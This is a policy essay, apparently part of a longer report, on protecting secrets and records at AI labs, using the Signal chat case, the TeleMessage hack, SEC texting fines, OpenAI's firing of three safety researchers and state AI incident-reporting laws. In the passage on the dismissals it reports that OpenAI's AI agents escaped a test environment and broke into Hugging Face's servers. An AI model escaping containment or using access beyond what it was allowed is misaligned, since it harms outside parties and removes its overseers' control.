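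The suit ended without a final ruling on whether the officials had broken the law. Five agencies filed further declarations on 30 April 2026, according to American Oversight's case page (2025). The parties asked to end the case the same day, and the court dismissed it on 1 May "with prejudice", which prevents American Oversight from bringing the same claims again (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Cabinet, Nonprofit End Suit Aiming to Recover Signal Chat*, 2026).

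The president's senior advisers come under a different law, the Presidential Records Act. In April 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the act was unconstitutional. Judge John Bates ordered the White House on 20 May to keep obeying it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). The injunction covers Signal messages, according to CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026), a statement from one of the groups that brought the case.

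Both laws exist mainly so that the public, Congress and later historians can find out what the government did. A private lab has no general duty to document its decisions for the public. If it copied the government's rule, it would store even trivial messages for people who have no right to see them.

A lab has its own reason to keep some records, which is to find out what leaked and to whom. That mainly requires knowing who belonged to a channel, when each person joined, which files they opened and who approved any exception. A log of these details can show that a contractor was in the channel when somebody posted a training recipe, without duplicating the recipe.

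### The archive as a target

Waltz later used an app that was supposed to combine Signal with proper record-keeping. A Reuters photographer captured his phone screen at a cabinet meeting on 30 April 2025. It showed a modified version of Signal from TeleMessage, an Israeli company whose apps sent a copy of every message to an archive. Within days, a hacker broke into the company's systems.

Lee and Cox (2025) reported in *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked* that a hacker obtained snapshots of data that TeleMessage's server had captured for debugging. Some contained usernames and passwords for the company's administration panel, which the hacker used to log in. The whole process took 15 to 20 minutes.

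The stolen material included message fragments and the contact details of customs officials, but no messages from Waltz or cabinet members. One screen appeared to list 747 customs officials. A Reuters review found more than 60 government users in the data, and TeleMessage suspended the service on 5 May, according to KSL's *Hacker who breached communications app used by Trump aide stole government data*. Lawfare counted two reported breaches.

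TeleMessage's extra copy lacked Signal's end-to-end encryption on its way from the phone to the customer's archive. An executive at Smarsh, TeleMessage's parent company, had told the New York Times, "We do not de-encrypt," according to the Columbia Journalism Review. But Lee and Cox found that the hacker had obtained readable messages on their way to the archive, which is hard to reconcile with the executive's statement.

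TeleMessage archived messages unusually poorly. An app could encrypt the extra copy on the phone so that only the customer's archive can decrypt it, leaving the vendor with nothing readable to leak. Even then, one key might open every employee's messages, whereas breaking into one phone exposes only that person's conversations.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, whose staff appeared in the data, said it had seen no evidence of danger to customers' accounts because it didn't use the tool to share passwords or other data needed to access them. Few AI labs could be sure that their chat archives contain no passwords or similar access data.

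If 2,000 employees each send 50 messages a working day, and one message in 100,000 contains a credential, the archive gains one credential a day. At 250 working days a year, a three-year archive holds 750 credentials, while an archive that keeps messages for only 30 days holds about 21. If every credential expires within a day, a thief would find at most one or two working credentials in either archive. Expiry does not protect messages that explain a training method, so a lab that discusses research in chat has a much stronger reason to keep the archive small.

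### Messages that companies have to keep

A lab can't always delete old messages when it wants to. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, which usually means switching off automatic deletion for the people involved. If it deletes messages to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the company. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google over its app store, and in 2023 the judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats. He told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

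AI labs are involved in a lot of litigation, so some senior staff may rarely be free to delete anything. OpenAI's dispute with Apple, for example, concerns what employees copied and sent. Even a lab that normally keeps almost nothing should plan to protect an archive. It can store the preserved messages separately and give access only to the lawyers who need them, instead of leaving them searchable in everyone's chat app.

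American brokers and investment advisers have a broader duty to keep records, which covers many of their business communications. In December 2021, regulators began a campaign against texting about business on private phones. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in its results for the 2024 financial year that it had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties. The SEC and the futures markets regulator together imposed nearly $3.6 billion, according to Compliance Week. Firms also admitted their failures and had to hire independent consultants to review their record-keeping.

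These cases show that a government can impose a records rule on private companies and make violations expensive. It is unclear from them whether bankers now text less about business, because the totals measure only the violations that regulators found and punished. Archiving also brought its own risks, since Lee and Cox noted that financial institutions might use tools like TeleMessage to comply with such rules.

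The head of the Investment Company Institute, the fund managers' trade body, called the punishments "vastly disproportionate" in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026). According to Nicodemus (2026), Mark Uyeda of the SEC has since said that the agency will no longer prioritise cases about messaging alone and will pursue firms that cause harm or are likely to.

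Waiting for harm before acting is a reasonable use of investigators' time, and a regulator can still compensate a cheated investor afterwards. But this approach wouldn't work well for model weights, because nobody can recall a stolen model.

The rule is still in force. A federal judge refused to dismiss the SEC's messaging claims against Arete Wealth Management and rejected the argument that the rule was unconstitutionally vague (Choe and Patrone, 2026). The SEC nevertheless put two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October 2026. One would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such", which helps determine which of a broker's messages the rule covers, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026).

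A similar rule for AI labs would have the same problem, because almost any conversation at a lab could be about "the model". A regulator could avoid this by listing the records it wants, such as grants of access to the weights, exceptions to security rules, reports of exposures and the results of safety tests. A lab would then have to keep far less than a bank does, and most of it would come from logs a careful lab has anyway.

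### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Defence secrecy is generally based on the idea that outsiders pose less risk when they know less. That idea doesn't suit an AI lab, which needs outsiders to test whether its models are dangerous and to challenge any claim it makes that they are safe. Outsiders can't do this well without some confidential information.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, and said on 1 October that they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive material. The Wall Street Journal described them as safety researchers who had allegedly shared material with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026). Bloomberg described them as two safety researchers and a research programme manager, and the outside organisation as a group that tests AI models,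 according to *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg's source said that some of the information concerned how OpenAI's systems are built.

The three then identified themselves as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported both sides. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

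Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. If so, the recipients may have differed from case to case, which could explain some of the disagreement between the first reports. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Riley reported that the company told CBS News its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct.

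OpenAI has not published what the three shared, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both sides' main claims could be true, because an employee whose job is to help an evaluator can still give that evaluator more than the company allowed.

Some information relevant to safety is also commercially sensitive. To judge whether a company can trust its monitoring of a model, an evaluator may need to know how the company trained it, which a rival would also like to know. Removing sensitive details helps only if the employee and the company agree on which details are sensitive, and their whole dispute may be about a few paragraphs that each would have labelled differently.

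OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Riley noted that Aschenbrenner later said he was fired after sharing a safety document with outside researchers.

The three researchers said they feared that how OpenAI talked about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. This could happen even if the company had good grounds for firing them. Their former colleagues know that something the researchers shared with outsiders was forbidden, but can't tell from the public statements what it was. The safest response for an employee is to tell evaluators as little as possible, and the evaluators might then miss a dangerous fault.

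The law offers limited help in a dispute like this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power over the problem, but not to an evaluator such as METR. Federal trade-secret law grants immunity for confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to officials and lawyers, but also excludes reports to evaluators.

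### Evaluators inside the company

Agreements can settle in advance what an evaluator may see, so that individual employees don't have to guess. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

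These arrangements add insiders, who can paste a token into the wrong chat as easily as an engineer can. But six more people probably add little risk at a company with thousands of employees.

In the Signal case, the inspector general was an outside examiner with an office established by law, yet the Pentagon refused to hand over Hegseth's phone and the fuller copy of the chat. An evaluator who depends on a contract with an AI lab could presumably meet the same resistance when access matters most, and the lab could decline to renew the contract. The agreement should therefore say what happens if the lab refuses a request. At a minimum, it should let the evaluator disclose the refusal publicly, as the inspector general did.

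### Whether a lab must report an exposure

Suppose an engineer accidentally posts a public link to a new model's weights, a stranger downloads them, and nobody is hurt in the following weeks. In the United States, a law on AI safety may not require a report, though most people would probably expect it to.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But unauthorised access to weights, or theft of them, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The engineer's mistake would not qualify under that part of the definition unless it led to someone's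 death or injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The version the state legislature passed in 2025 listed the "inadvertent release" of weights among the events a developer might have to report, if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Before signing the act, the governor agreed amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, so the final wording probably has the same gap. That is a pity, because the earlier text closely described an honest mistake.

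Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could discover an unreported exposure, but possibly a year after it happened.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering the example. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of them. They also agree to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders. A developer would find it hard to argue that a breach wasn't serious if a stranger had copied a frontier model, but it could reasonably say that there was nothing to report if the engineer removed the link before anybody opened it. The code is voluntary, although the EU's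 AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to protect them adequately and to report serious incidents.

Investors might learn of a leak of model weights before a safety regulator does. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The SEC said at the time that accidental exposures can count. Losing a model's weights could easily be material for a lab that depends heavily on that model, though a company as large as Google might decide that it was not.

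None of these rules clearly covers the near misses a lab could learn most from, such as a valid access token left in a public channel for an hour before anyone notices.

### Rules that a lab can copy

Need-to-know access requires no special legal power. Officials with a clearance may see classified information only if their work requires it, and applying that test to the Signal group would have made it much smaller. According to the U.S. District Court, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and someone else from his department had the chat on their phones. The Treasury may have needed to know that a strike was coming, since an attack near a shipping route can affect oil prices and sanctions, but it's hard to see why the department needed the launch time of the second group of F-18s. A lab could apply the same test to each detail in a message as well as each person in a channel. For example, an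 executive who has to approve a launch date needs to know whether the model is ready but doesn't need to know how the engineers fixed its training.

The Federal Records Act requires agency heads to report "actual, impending, or threatened" losses of records. A lab's internal incident-reporting rule should likewise apply before anyone is hurt. Staff would report any credential, link or restricted document that reached the wrong place, even if they had already removed it and nobody seemed to have looked. The lab could then remove the names and secrets and share the pattern with other labs, which use similar tools and presumably make similar mistakes.

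A leak should be reported to someone who wasn't involved in it. Rubio was both a member of the chat and acting Archivist, which shows how easily this can go wrong when one person holds two jobs. At a lab, the head of security might have been in the channel where the leak occurred, so staff need a second person they can report it to.

Exceptions need a named approver. The Pentagon was unclear about who could approve an outside messaging app, so people could assume they had permission, and Hegseth's "sole discretion" meant that nobody in the department could refuse him. A lab can name one person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, to decide whether an employee may use another channel or share a restricted detail. That person shouldn't decide their own requests. If the chief executive wants an exception, a board member could decide.

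In the OpenAI dispute, such a person could have written a dated note listing what Korbak was allowed to tell METR. The note would have protected Korbak if he followed it and supported OpenAI's case if he didn't.
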